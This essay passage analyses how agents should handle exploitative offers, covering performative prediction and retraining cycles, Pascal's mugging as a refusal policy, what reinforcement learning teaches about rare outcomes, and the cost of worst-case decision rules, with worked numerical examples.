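Suppose the $1 buyer accepts a random share q of its offers, and the share of offers that come from cheats rises in proportion to q, so that the honest share is 1 − 0.9q. The honest share then falls from 100% if it buys nothing to 10% if it buys everything. Its average gain per offer is q × (5 × (1 − 0.9q) − 1).

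| Share of offers bought | Honest offers | Average gain per offer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $0 |
| 44% | 60% | $0.89 |
| 89% | 20% | $0 |
| All | 10% | −$0.50 |

Developers often respond to a shift by retraining on recent data. If this agent has been buying everything, 10% of the offers in its recent data are honest, so retraining teaches it to buy nothing. The cheats then leave, the next data contain only honest offers, and retraining teaches it to buy everything again. The agent alternates between losing 50 cents per offer and earning nothing.

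Perdomo and colleagues call a policy *stable* if it is already the best response to the distribution it produces, so retraining would not change it. Here the stable policy is to buy 89% of offers. At that rate, 20% of offers are honest, buying and refusing are equally good, and the agent earns nothing on average. The *optimal* policy is to buy 44%, which earns 89 cents per offer, but it isn't stable. At that rate, 60% of offers are honest and each purchase gains $2 on average, so retraining would make the agent buy every offer, which would bring the cheats back.

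"Performative Prediction" proves that retraining settles close to the optimal policy under two conditions. The distribution must respond gently to changes in the policy, and the loss must be curved enough that a small change in the data calls for only a small change in the policy. The buyer breaks the second condition, because its best response jumps between buying everything and buying nothing when honesty crosses 20%.

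In a later review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, where a model does well by predicting its data, from steering, where it does well by moving the data towards something more favourable. The policy of buying 44% steers, since it gives up good purchases to keep cheats away. Accurate beliefs alone don't keep them away, so at the stable point an agent correctly thinks each offer has a 20% chance of being honest, yet earns nothing. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that predictions can match the outcomes they help to cause and still explain none of the variation among them.

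### Refusing muggers as a policy

The same reasoning applies to Pascal's mugger. Suppose a mugger spends 50 cents' worth of effort on each attempt and asks for five dollars. He profits on average if the agent pays more than 10% of the time. If one message in 10,000 is such a demand, an agent that always pays loses an average of 0.05 cents per message, which a test would hardly detect. If other muggers learn that the agent pays, and one message in ten becomes a demand, the average loss rises to 50 cents per message.

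An agent known never to pay gives muggers no reason to target it. But muggers have to be able to see the commitment, and the agent has to keep it even when a single payment looks small. Many users may run the same agent, and anyone can test a copy of it, so muggers could learn its policy quickly. This increases the risk to an agent that pays, but it also makes it easier for an agent to show that it reliably refuses.

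One participant in an online discussion believed that even an agent that only maximises expected value would refuse, if it accounted for how muggers respond to its whole strategy. This works if the threats come only from people who expect to profit, because committing to refuse then makes a vast harm less likely, and so committing has the higher expected value.

But a mugger might not know about the policy, or might carry out his threat regardless. If the agent's utility function is unbounded, the decision depends on which of these tiny probabilities is larger, so the policy doesn't remove the original difficulty. It helps even less with an offer like the one Bostrom's Pascal receives. Nobody punishes Pascal for refusing, but if the mugger is honest, Pascal misses out on 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

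### Would ordinary training teach an agent to refuse?

Another participant in such a discussion thought ordinary reinforcement learning would solve the problem, because an agent that believes extraordinary claims would be exploited, suffer for it, and learn to stop believing them.

A simple learner does work this way. It keeps an estimate of the reward for paying a mugger and corrects it after each attempt:

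new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward received − old estimate)

Suppose the agent initially believes a promise of $100 in return for $5, so its estimate is $95. Each time it pays and gets nothing, its reward is −$5. Its estimate falls below zero after 29 muggings, which cost it $145 in total. Even if it had initially expected a reward worth 10¹⁸ dollars, it would stop paying after 379 muggings. The promise affects only the agent's initial estimate, and the rewards it then receives gradually override that estimate.

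This requires such offers to occur in training. If they make up one input in a million, an agent trained on a million inputs will probably see at most two or three. Designers could add simulated muggings, but they would have to decide how often the simulated muggers keep their word. If the simulated muggers never do, the agent learns the designers' prior about muggers, and perhaps only about muggers who resemble the simulated ones.

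A learner that judges offers by what it has received will also refuse good long shots. A $1 ticket with one chance in 10,000 of paying $50,000 is worth $5, so buying it gains $4 on average. An agent that tries 1,000 such tickets in training has about a 90% chance of never winning, in which case it will conclude that they are a waste of money. In effect, it ignores any outcome too rare to have turned up in training, like Nicolausian discounting with a threshold that nobody chose.

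A sceptic in the discussion asked whether such an agent would also learn to accept small, reliable gains that carry a rare risk of an enormous loss. It probably would. Suppose an action earns one cent but has one chance in 10,000 of costing $1,000, for an average loss of about nine cents. Again, about 90% of agents that try it 1,000 times will never incur the large loss and will learn to keep going. An attacker could offer deals with this kind of hidden risk, exploiting the same learning that protects the agent from a mugger's promises.

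Training might work better if it taught the agent to distinguish offers by their evidence instead of their size. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky wondered whether he would refuse because of an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments that "anyone could make". Someone can make such an argument whether or not it is true, so hearing it shouldn't change the agent's probabilities. An agent that had learned this would ignore a stranger's bare promise but could still buy the lottery ticket if the lottery's published accounts showed that it paid its winners. Learning this would take training data with both kinds of offer, including enough genuine long shots for some to succeed. It also wouldn't help an agent whose prior already gives the mugger's story too much weight.

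### What a guarantee costs

The $1 buyer could refuse every offer and never lose money, but at 99.9% honesty it would give up gains of $3.995 per offer. The table compares that policy with three others, one of which pays 50 cents to check each seller and then buys only from honest ones. The last column gives each policy's largest shortfall, across all levels of honesty, relative to the better of always buying and never buying.

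| Policy | Gain at 99.9% honesty | Gain at 10% | Gain at 0% | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always buy | $3.995 | −$0.50 | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Buy 80% at random | $3.196 | −$0.40 | −$0.80 | $0.80 |
| Check every seller | $3.496 | −$0.10 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| Never buy | $0 | $0 | $0 | $4.00 |

Never buying has the best worst case but also the largest shortfall. If the check is reliable, checking every offer gives up 50 cents per offer in an honest market and limits the loss to 50 cents per offer in a dishonest one. Checking beats buying blindly when fewer than half the offers are honest, but below 12.5% the agent does better by never buying. To use these thresholds, the agent has to estimate what share of the offers are honest.

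Image classifiers lose ordinary accuracy when they are made robust, but how much depends on the data. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points on the original photographs but did not lower it on black-and-white digits. The loss can be large even when a network is made robust to a mild and well-understood change. *Unadversarial Examples* (2020) cites work in which making a network robust to JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking image files, significantly reduced its ordinary accuracy.

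Worst-case guarantees have a further problem when the stakes have no limit. A rule that considers only the worst outcome ignores probability. Bostrom's mugger offers a reward, so an agent following this rule keeps its wallet, because the worst result of paying is losing it. But Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, and the worst result of refusing is that 3↑↑↑↑3 people die. The agent pays him however unlikely his story is, which makes it even easier to rob than an agent that maximises expected value. An agent that minimises its largest shortfall pays both muggers. These rules protect the $1 buyer only because nobody can make it lose more than $1 or miss out on more than $4. Before using either rule, an agent that deals with muggers would need a bounded utility function, or a rule for which outcomes a stranger's words can add to the calculation.
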